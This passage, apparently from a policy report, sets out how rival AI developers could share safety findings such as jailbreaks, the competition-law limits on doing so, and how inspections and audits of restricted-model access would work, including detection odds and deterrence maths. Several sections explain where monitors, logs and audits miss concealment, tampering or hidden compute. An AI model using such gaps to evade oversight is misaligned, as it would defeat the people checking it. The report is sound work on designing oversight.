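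The Forum's nine categories are a good start for defining permitted use. The agreement should also name the people who may read a shared finding and keep them separate from the teams that set prices or plan products. That separation will be imperfect because some safety researchers also train models, so developers should leave the method out of the most sensitive findings wherever a warning or a test is enough.

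The permitted delay before publication should depend on how long a defence takes. The limits below are suggestions.

| Finding | What defenders need to do | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Update filters or retrain the model | After 30 days |
| Software flaw | Write and distribute a patch | Up to 14 days after a patch is ready, and within 90 days in any case |
| Weakness in cryptography | Replace the affected method | General warning at once; details after migration, with a review every three months |
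| New route to a biological weapon | Develop detection or treatment, if possible | No recipe; warn those who can build defences and review every year |

An independent reviewer should approve any extension of these delays, because a company may want more time merely to avoid embarrassment. The delay should end early for anything that outsiders publish or attackers start using, since secrecy then mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

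The onward-sharing clause should cover contractors, parent companies and governments. A member that has to hand over a finding should tell the other members unless the law forbids it. Governments often need to know, but the members should decide beforehand which agencies to tell and include one whose job is defence. The NSA can help fix a weakness in cryptography, but its intelligence work gives it a reason to keep the weakness secret.

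The Forum doesn't want taking part in sharing to trigger legal duties to report incidents, because companies would then share less. That is reasonable for near misses. But the agreement must state that telling rivals about an incident doesn't replace a report the law already requires. Otherwise, companies could use the group to keep serious incidents from regulators.

Each member should consent in advance to inspection of its access records, security and compliance with the duty to share. Without inspection, the threat of expulsion does little to stop a member from withholding its findings. Inspectors should come from outside the competing companies, because a rival's inspector would see what the inspected company most wants to hide. An outside inspector can report whether a member complied without passing on its secrets.

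The liability clause should protect members that share a mistaken finding in good faith, but make them pay for leaks caused by carelessness. No company could cover the damage from a major attack, so it is more practical to have each member put down a deposit, which it loses after a serious breach, than to impose unlimited liability. The deposit should rise with a company's revenue, because a sum that would bankrupt a start-up might not deter Google.

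### Competition law

Under American competition law, courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals, particularly those to restrict output or exclude someone. They treat some of these as illegal in themselves, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Public safety is a weak defence under either approach. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public.

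Two other cases concern membership. In 1945 the Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose rules barred members from supplying news to outsiders and helped them block competitors from joining. In 1985 the Court held that a cooperative of office-supply shops didn't automatically break the law by expelling a member, unless it had market power or controlled something essential for competing. A group that exchanges jailbreaks probably doesn't control anything essential, but one that decides who may use the only leading cyber models might.

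Joint decisions about customers are therefore riskier than joint warnings. If Anthropic refuses a security firm, the firm can still apply to OpenAI. If the two companies agree on a common list of firms to refuse, a firm that one of them lists by mistake is refused by both and may have no other supplier. Developers can share evidence of an attack, but each should make its own decision about the customer.

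Fear of antitrust law already limits cooperation against distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

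A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect sharing and assistance aimed at six kinds of AI security risk, as well as coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. A company claiming this protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and would need internal controls on what it received. It would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, and courts could still stop conduct likely to increase the risks. The Just Security contributors who support the bill helped develop the proposal behind it, so their confidence that companies couldn't abuse it deserves some caution.

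Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* similarly argues that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

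Guidance is slower and weaker than its supporters imply. A review letter can take months, too long when attackers are already exploiting a jailbreak, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September 2026 over an alleged public agreement to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The suit concerns a collective slowdown, which restricts competition far more than exchanging warnings does. Congress could reasonably protect the exchange of warnings and leave slowdowns to case-by-case approval. If it does protect joint delays, the duty to notify the Justice Department should also cover decisions to refuse or expel a developer.

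### Established firms and newcomers

Critics think safety groups help established companies keep newcomers out. The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

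The Forum's membership partly supports the critics, since it includes neither SpaceXAI nor any start-ups or smaller companies. A newcomer has to rediscover dangers that members learn about from one another, and may look less safe to customers and regulators as a result. If the members also write the industry's safety standards, they can choose requirements they already meet. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned a standards body without government oversight.

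Defenders of these groups reply that a small membership keeps secrets better, and that a warning about a jailbreak doesn't help anyone build a more profitable model. The Forum also plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and the July bill would protect small companies as well as large ones. Secrecy is a good reason to keep the details of a new weapon or an unpatched flaw within a small group, but a much weaker reason to restrict ordinary safety information, since a start-up's unsafe model can harm the public as easily as Google's can.

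A group with few members can still warn many developers. When a jailbreak affects an outside developer's model, the group could send that developer a description and a test for free, while withholding the rest of its files. Newcomers that are ready to protect more sensitive findings could join on a trial basis, with dues linked to revenue. The group should not be able to make membership a condition for releasing a model or selling to the government, because its members could then decide which of their competitors may do so.

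## Planning random inspections

An inspector can examine a member's records and talk to its staff to verify what the member has only attested to, such as its background checks. In a random inspection, the member or the timing is chosen at random, so members can't prepare for the visit or assume they will escape one.

### What an inspector would check

| Subject | What the inspector compares | Possible violation |
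|---|---|---|
| Who holds access | Approved users with the payroll, and login times with leaving dates | A former employee's account is still active |
| Usage logs | A random sample of sessions with the written permission for each job | Someone built an attack on a server they had no permission to test |
| Custody of weights | Storage devices and outbound traffic with the site's inventory | The site has an unlisted backup drive |
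| Device security | A sample of laptops with the settings the member promised | Someone ran a session from a home computer |
| Onward sharing | Reports sent to clients with the model's raw output | A client has its own login |

Most members have only hosted access, so they have no weights to guard. Inspectors check the security of weights at protected facilities, cloud providers and the holder's own data centres, where a thief could do the most damage.

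At a security-testing firm, for example, the inspector could draw sessions from the holder's records and ask the firm who authorised each test. The firm should have the answer on file. If it can't explain a session, the inspector can ask the employee who ran it.

### The rights an inspector needs

A day's notice is a reasonable compromise, provided the holder saves a copy of the logs before telling the member. Given a week, the member could close a forgotten account and delete the evidence, but an inspector who arrives unannounced might find nobody in the office who can open the records.

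Inspectors need to enter the member's offices because they can't tell remotely who is sitting at an approved user's desk. They also need to take away copies of logs to compare with other records and to prove a violation if the member disputes it. Interviews should be private, since employees are more likely to mention a shared password when their manager isn't in the room. The agreement should forbid members from punishing staff for what they tell an inspector.

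Members will worry about exposing secrets unrelated to the inspection, such as unfixed flaws in their clients' systems. An inspector can reduce this exposure by first looking at a list of sessions without their contents, then opening only a random sample. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure called managed access. A country under inspection may cover equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

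### What the published terms allow

The terms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish for their restricted models let the companies monitor use and, in some cases, demand information. The terms don't give anyone the right to enter a member's premises, interview its staff or arrive at short notice.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with "reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify how they use the model. Under the *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic shows applicants any additional programme terms before they join, so those terms could include an inspection clause that the public can't see. An independent inspector would probably need such a clause even to read the logs, because the commercial terms let Anthropic share a customer's confidential content only with its own employees, agents and advisers.

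Members of OpenAI's cyber programme promise that their application is accurate and must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must report any misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for its life sciences model GPT-Rosalind, sets similar conditions, and its applicants also certify their own answers.

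OpenAI could introduce inspections quickly. Its cyber and biology terms let it demand "additional documentation or assurances" and make continued access depend on new requirements, so it could tell members to admit an inspector or lose access. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice.

Google can review more of what some customers do with its competitors' models than with its own. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which covers the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models on Google's cloud, lets it store requests and replies for up to 60 days and have staff read them when necessary. For the version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer cyber restrictions, Google keeps logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days. By default, its staff can't read the logs of customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of accepting the online terms. Inspections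 would be especially useful for those customers, because otherwise only automated software checks their use.

### The chance of finding a violation

Suppose a scheme has 200 members, four of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 20 members at random. Assume for now that an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. The first violator escapes with probability 180/200. If it does, 179 of the remaining 199 places are outside the sample, so the second escapes with probability 179/199, and so on:

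chance that all four escape = 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 ≈ 65%

The inspectors therefore find at least one violator about 35% of the time. To reach 95%, they would have to visit 105 members, more than half the scheme. Even then, they would find all four violators only about 7% of the time.

Real inspections miss things. The last column of the table shows the results if an inspection catches only 70% of the violators it visits.

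| Members inspected | At least one violator found, perfect detection | At least one violator found, 70% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 25% |
| 50 | 69% | 54% |
| 105 | 95% | 84% |
| 151 | Over 99% | 95% |

Finding violations within one member requires a different sample. If 1% of a member's sessions break the rules and the inspector reads n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

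If 1% of sessions break the rules, an inspector who reads 300 randomly chosen sessions has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If the inspector recognises only 70% of the bad sessions, the chance falls to 88%, and getting back to 95% takes 427 sessions. If only one session in 1,000 breaks the rules, a 95% chance requires reading about 3,000 sessions, even with perfect recognition. Random samples are therefore good for finding repeated violations, such as testing servers without permission, but poor for finding the one session in which an insider built a weapon. To find that session, inspectors should also read every session that the holder's software has flagged.

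*SciCheck* (2026) tested this kind of sampling on AI training. A developer saves its model's weights at intervals during training, and a verifier re-runs ten randomly chosen segments to check whether they produce the weights the developer reported. When the researchers fabricated 10% of a run, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed, depending on the type of model, compared with the formula's prediction of at most 35%. When they fabricated half of a run, none passed.

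The worst result came from one type of image-recognition network, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of the 22, the sample had missed every fabricated segment, so a larger sample would have helped, but a better test of each segment would have made almost no difference. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes a similar calculation for customers who want to check that a provider is running their model honestly. If someone has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, checking ten finds the tampering about 65% of the time.

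Repeating inspections also raises the chance of finding a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines eight of a company's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in those. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one year and about a 69% chance over three. The book recommends improving detection and targeting over adding auditors. Automated checks may well be cheaper than people, but in this example perfect detection would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, while examining 16 controls would raise it to 64%.

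Inspectors can also accuse innocent members. Suppose they visit all 200 members, catch 70% of the four violators and wrongly find a violation at 5% of the others. They would make about 2.8 correct findings and 9.8 false ones, so more than three-quarters of their findings would be wrong. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a similar problem with automatic sensors, which measured an AI chip's electric current to check whether the chip was doing the work its operator had declared. One detector gave similar scores to hidden training, honest training and computing unrelated to AI, and it raised the alarm almost constantly when the undeclared work was unrelated to AI. The tests covered only one small model on one chip, so other equipment may do better, but an alarm should lead to a closer look before anyone punishes a member.

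### How large the penalty has to be

The main purpose of inspections is to make members follow the rules in the first place. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, puts deterrence first, followed by detecting any violations as reliably and quickly as possible. A member that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is larger than its gain from cheating:

chance of inspection × chance of detection × penalty > gain

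If inspectors visit 10% of members a year and catch 70% of violations among those they visit, a violator has a 7% chance of being caught that year. To deter violations, the penalty must exceed about 14 times the gain (1 ÷ 0.07). If a violator who is caught also loses the gain, a further penalty of about 13 times the gain is enough.

A security firm that could make $100,000 by selling a client access to its login would have to expect a penalty of more than $1.4 million to be deterred. Anthropic's ordinary terms limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for certain claims by third parties. If the firm pays $200,000 a year, losing access would have to cost it at least another $1.2 million. That might deter a firm whose business depends on the model, but it wouldn't deter a front company that planned to close anyway. OpenAI's cyber terms lift the ordinary limits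 on a customer's liability, so OpenAI can threaten a larger penalty.

How long the evidence lasts matters as much as the size of the penalty. Anthropic usually deletes requests and replies after 30 days. Suppose a member breaks the rules once, and the only evidence is in those records. If inspections happen at random, once every ten years on average, the chance of one in the following 30 days is about 0.8%. If 70% of inspections catch the violation, the penalty would have to be about 170 times the gain. If the evidence lasted three years and inspectors could review all of it, the chance of getting caught would be about 20%, and a penalty of about five times the gain would be enough. Anthropic can keep flagged sessions for longer, but random inspections are needed to find the violations its software doesn't flag. Members should therefore at least record who ran each session and for which job,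 in storage they can't alter. The record could leave out the most sensitive contents.

Raising the penalty may accomplish less than this calculation suggests, because inspectors respond to incentives too. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000, catches 70% of violations and prevents $1 million of harm whenever it catches one. An inspector who decides case by case will visit a member only if the chance of a violation is above 2.9%:

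$20,000 ÷ (0.7 × $1,000,000) ≈ 2.9%

If members cheat less often than that, the inspector saves money by not visiting, and cheating becomes attractive again. In theory, violations settle at about 2.9%. Doubling the penalty doesn't change that figure, because the inspector can then deter members with half as many visits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that later work has debated whether it holds with repeated inspections or more players.

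The inspector can escape the paradox by committing to a rate of inspection. Game theorists call this leadership, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) shows that it applies naturally to inspections. If members know that inspectors will make 20 visits this year whatever happens, and the penalty is high enough, they have no reason to cheat. The scheme should therefore publish the number of inspections, pay for them in advance and require inspectors to carry them out even after years without a violation.

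*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a different arrangement, in which an AI company and its auditor each choose without seeing the other's choice. This resembles many real audits, where the auditor doesn't disclose when the inspection will happen or how thorough it will be. Keeping the date secret stops members from cleaning up beforehand, but keeping the overall inspection rate secret is less useful because members may underestimate it.

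### Random, risk-based or mixed selection

Inspectors can often do better than choosing members purely at random because they have some idea of who is likely to cheat. For example, a member might have tripled its usage in a month or changed owners. But if inspectors visit only members that look risky, a careful violator will try to look safe to avoid inspection.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 members look risky, and that inspectors again have 20 visits and always detect a violation when they visit. They can choose 20 members at random from all 200, make all 20 visits within the risky-looking group, or make 12 visits to that group and eight to the other members.

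| Selection | Three of four violators look risky | All four violators look safe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 35% |
| Risk-based | 88% | 0% |
| Mixed | 68% | 19% |

The mixed plan is the best choice for most schemes. It finds most of the clumsy violators, and nobody can rule out an inspection by looking respectable. But a safe-looking member faces only a 5% chance of inspection. If inspections detect 70% of violations, the penalty needed to deter that member rises to about 29 times the gain from a violation. A scheme with weak penalties should therefore make more of its visits at random.

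Inspectors should keep recently inspected members in the draw. Otherwise, a member inspected in January could do as it liked until December. Inspectors also need a source of random numbers that nobody in the scheme controls, such as the results of a public lottery held after the list of members is fixed. Members could then check that an inspector hadn't singled them out, and a holder couldn't quietly protect its largest customer from inspection.

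### Two field experiments

Measuring whether inspections work is hard because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might show that inspected workplaces have more accidents, even if the inspections prevent some. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary statistical corrections for this can give highly inaccurate results. Random selection avoids the problem, and researchers have used it to study inspections in California and Gujarat, India.

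In California, the state's workplace safety agency chose some firms in high-injury industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency hadn't inspected. In data from 1996 to 2006, injuries fell by about 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Sales, payroll and the firms' chances of survival didn't measurably change.

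The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its sample, so they matched the inspected firms with comparison firms by industry and region. The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, rated the causal evidence as moderate for this reason. It also noted that inspectors had some discretion over which selected firms they visited. But the inspected and comparison firms had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

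The Gujarat experiment had a stronger design and a less encouraging result. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to increase inspections of industrial plants. They assigned 481 of 960 plants to extra inspections and kept the rest as a comparison group, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run field experiments. Each plant in the first group had one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. This more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly.

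Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The regulator had a good idea of which plants were dirtiest and might visit one of them ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator achieved this with poor information about the plants, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

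The results differ partly because the experiments tested different things. In California, researchers compared inspected firms with uninspected ones. The Gujarat experiment added random visits to a system that already concentrated on the worst plants. A first visit may reveal problems that a manager is happy to fix because the repairs are cheap, such as a missing guard on a machine, whereas a polluting factory may need expensive equipment. The regulator in Gujarat also couldn't punish every violator, so a plant with moderate pollution had less to fear from a visit.

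California's inspections weren't purely random either, since the agency drew its firms from high-injury industries. Both experiments are therefore consistent with choosing a group by risk and then selecting randomly within it. A new AI scheme would resemble California at first, because its members would never have been inspected. As the holder learned which members caused trouble, the scheme would become more like Gujarat, and the inspectors should then shift more visits to the riskier members.

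### Nuclear, chemical and laboratory inspections

During the Cold War, years of Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms-control agreements, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and other methods that didn't require entering the other country. Later agreements went much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the START I treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it.

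The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations across most of the world, making roughly 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. Its standard agreements let it make some routine inspections without notice, chosen by random sampling. After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, the agency developed an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. They can visit many other locations with 24 hours' notice, or any place on a site they are already inspecting with two hours' notice. AI inspectors would have the same problem the IAEA had in Iraq if they checked only the accounts and devices that a member had told them about.

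The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons uses a weighted lottery to choose which ordinary chemical plants to inspect. Before the pandemic, 169 of its 241 industry inspections a year were at these plants. There were more than 4,000 such plants, so the average one had about a 4% chance of a visit in a given year. Plants get five days' notice, and a company can't easily dismantle and clean a production line in that time. Five days would be far too long for a member of an AI-sharing group, which could delete a log in seconds.

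Members of the convention can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country. The country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border, and can keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive. The organisation's executive council needs a three-quarters majority to block a request it considers abusive. Yet no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, from 1997 to 2025. A request is a public accusation, and the accused country may retaliate. Competing AI developers would probably be just as reluctant to accuse one another. Random inspections involve no accusation, so a scheme should rely mostly on them and let inspectors follow up confidential tips without naming the source.

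American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are the closest model for an AI agreement. Officials of the Federal Select Agent Program may enter a registered site without notice, inspect it and copy any records about the regulated work. The programme covers only a few hundred laboratories, about the number of organisations in Project Glasswing, and inspects each at least every three years, when its registration comes up for renewal.

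These inspections can still miss serious problems. For about a decade, Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, sent out anthrax samples that it believed it had killed with radiation. Some were still alive. Inspectors had visited Dugway, which was a registered laboratory, but the problem became known only in 2015, when a private company in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of the samples. The inspectors could have found it by testing some samples themselves. AI inspectors should likewise try to break a member's security rules, for example by trying to connect a blocked laptop, instead of only reading the security policy.

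### Proposals for inspecting AI hardware

Most proposals for AI inspections are about large-scale training, not customers' use of a finished model, but they are still relevant to places that hold the weights of a restricted model. An early and influential example is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under his plan, AI chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, compare those records with the training history the developer reported, and re-run parts of the training to check that the history was genuine.

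Sampling chips works well because a large training run needs many of them. If a forbidden run used a tenth of a company's chips, a random sample of 29 would include at least one of those with 95% probability. If it used only 1%, inspectors would need to sample 299. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one, so sampling would be much less likely to catch a thief who only wants to run it.

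Later proposals add ways to protect the company and to find what it hasn't declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring, which would show them little of the company's other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inventory audits and interviews with employees at chip factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using suppliers' records and aerial images to look for hidden data centres, and checking declared ones for hidden rooms. It warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which would make hidden computing harder to find.

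*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres use their chips. It points out that American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. Permanent inspectors would be reasonable at the few sites that hold the weights of a very dangerous model, but they wouldn't be worth the money at a security firm whose staff only have logins to the model.

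Remote monitoring is cheaper than a visit, but so far it can't replace one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much secret computing an inspector could rule out by measuring a data centre's electricity use. In its analysis, also re-running the operator's declared work gained the inspector almost nothing without sensors on site. This is a good reason to include a right of entry in the agreement, even if the scheme plans to do most checks remotely.

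*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections of data centres as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a proposed top level of auditing that combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and monitoring for active deception, which the researchers who proposed it consider "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A scheme can start with ordinary visits and logs, but its organisers shouldn't promise that these would catch a government determined to deceive inspectors.

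### Why model weights are harder to track than plutonium

Nuclear inspectors can compare the material a plant received with the material it shipped and still has. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it at the plant, so the accounts should show a shortfall if the plant loses eight kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors still have to allow for measurement errors.

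A thief can copy model weights without moving or changing the original file, which shows no sign that a copy exists. The copy can fit on a drive in someone's pocket and, unlike nuclear material, doesn't give off radiation. Finding every file in its place therefore tells an inspector almost nothing about whether someone has stolen the model. Inspectors have to look for evidence of copying instead, by examining outbound traffic, storage devices and records of who opened the files. If the facility's own staff can edit those records, a thief on the staff can remove the evidence before the inspector arrives, so someone outside the facility should hold a second copy of the records.

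Hosted access is easier to account for, because the holder can count a member's sessions and ask the member to explain them. If the holder recorded 4,000 sessions last month and the member's job records cover only 3,900, the inspector has 100 sessions to investigate. This works only if the holder keeps at least a list of sessions for every member, including members whose requests it doesn't store. Counting sessions can't show where an exploit went after an employee saved it, since people can copy the model's outputs as easily as its weights.

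## Giving outside overseers enough access and power

Inspectors can catch a member that breaks the rules, but the holder can make serious mistakes too. It might underestimate how dangerous a model is, admit the wrong organisation, or overlook a violation by a well-paying customer. A third-party overseer needs access to the evidence to find these mistakes and the authority to correct them.

### Three things to oversee

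Most outside checks today concern the holder's judgement of how dangerous its model is. GARP (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft agreed to submit models for review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government institute. METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed part of Anthropic's risk assessment. But Anthropic still makes the final judgement and largely decides which outsiders see which evidence.

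Outsiders pay much less attention to how members are chosen. The US government reviews applicants for Anthropic's highest cyber tier, and in June 2026 it briefly decided which partners could use Mythos 5. The companies that hold these capabilities decide on most other applications alone, and a rejected applicant can only ask the same company to reconsider.

Some people get access without applying to any programme. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors help train the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access without the filters. An auditor who checked only the list of approved members would have missed them.

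The holder does almost all the oversight of members' conduct. It monitors their use, investigates alerts and chooses the penalty. This creates a conflict of interest, because a violation by a member also suggests that the holder vetted that member badly.

### A ladder of powers

Suppose a scheme has admitted a security firm that invented its client list. An overseer could do more about it with each additional power.

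| Power | What the overseer could do | Why that might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Receive information | Read the firm's application and notice contradictions | The holder chooses what to send |
| Test the model | Measure how much harm the firm could do with its access | A test doesn't show what the firm has already done |
| Enter premises | Compare the holder's files with the firm's own records and interview staff | Nobody else learns the result |
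| Publish findings | Warn customers, insurers and legislators, who can put pressure on the holder | The holder can ignore the pressure, and the firm can't contest the findings |
| Hear appeals | Let the firm defend itself, and hear from honest applicants that the holder refused | The overseer's ruling is only advice |
| Order corrections | Make the holder vet the firm again and repair the check it passed | The firm keeps its access while the holder complies or stalls |
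| Suspend access | Cut the firm off until the holder has finished | A mistaken suspension could leave honest defenders without a tool they need |

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much an overseer can achieve by publishing. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After Anthropic gave it non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about internal use of the model, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release.

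METR expected Anthropic to revise its risk report. It updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for the expected changes and still found the conclusion inadequately supported. A company that cares about its reputation may correct an error once an outsider has pointed it out publicly, but METR couldn't make Anthropic run a better survey.

A holder can also take back powers it granted voluntarily. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, and had helped the company improve its defences. It may still get to test Mythos 5.1 later, but any findings would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.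 An overseer's right to test should therefore be in a law or a binding contract that the holder can't cancel just before a release.

Publication is also a poor remedy for some problems. If the overseer finds a trick that defeats the holder's filters, it can't describe the trick publicly until the holder has fixed them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest publishing a summary or redacted report while giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. They would let the company correct factual errors beforehand but not influence the conclusions.

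No single organisation needs all seven powers. A private auditor that could shut down a billion-dollar business would face enormous pressure and probably lawsuits, and it would have no democratic authority to make that decision. It would be better for auditors to collect evidence, run tests and publish the results, and for a public authority to hear appeals, order corrections and suspend access.

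### How much an audit can establish

Two auditors can both report finding no problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far others can rely on an audit. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
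| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Internal records, samples of logs, interviews, and models with the safeguards removed | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
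| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

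An AAL-1 audit could show what a sharing scheme's restricted model can do, but the auditor would have to take the holder's word that it follows its own vetting rules. At AAL-2, the auditor could draw a random sample of admissions and refusals, ask to see the evidence behind each and interview the reviewers. It could also repeat some of the holder's danger tests and check that members are using the model it tested. A holder that shares a capability it considers potentially catastrophic should therefore have an AAL-2 audit.

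Auditing every member this way would make little sense. Even at the lowest estimate for AAL-1, auditing 200 members would cost $60 million. A $1 million audit of the holder works out to $5,000 per member, and random inspections can check members' conduct for much less.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. One form of this mistake, which they call portfolio blindness, is examining the best-known system and missing a riskier one. Such an audit could miss Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms, for example. Auditors should therefore ask for a list of everyone who can use the model with weaker safeguards, including staff, contractors and testers, before deciding what to sample.

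Audit results also go out of date. If the holder relaxes a filter for its members the week after an audit, the auditor's conclusion may no longer hold. Each report should list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model, a new tier or a looser filter, and the holder should have to tell the auditor when it makes such a change.

### How deeply evaluators can test the model

The assurance levels describe the audit as a whole. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (ALs) for testing a model's dangerous abilities. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

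| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests, read the model's reasoning, switch off filters, and use a version without training to refuse | The topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, the safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Retrain the model on their own data, and see how likely it considered each possible next word | Detailed methods of the internal tests | At least 20 business days |
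| AL3 | Examine and alter the model's internal activity, and study the filters directly | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

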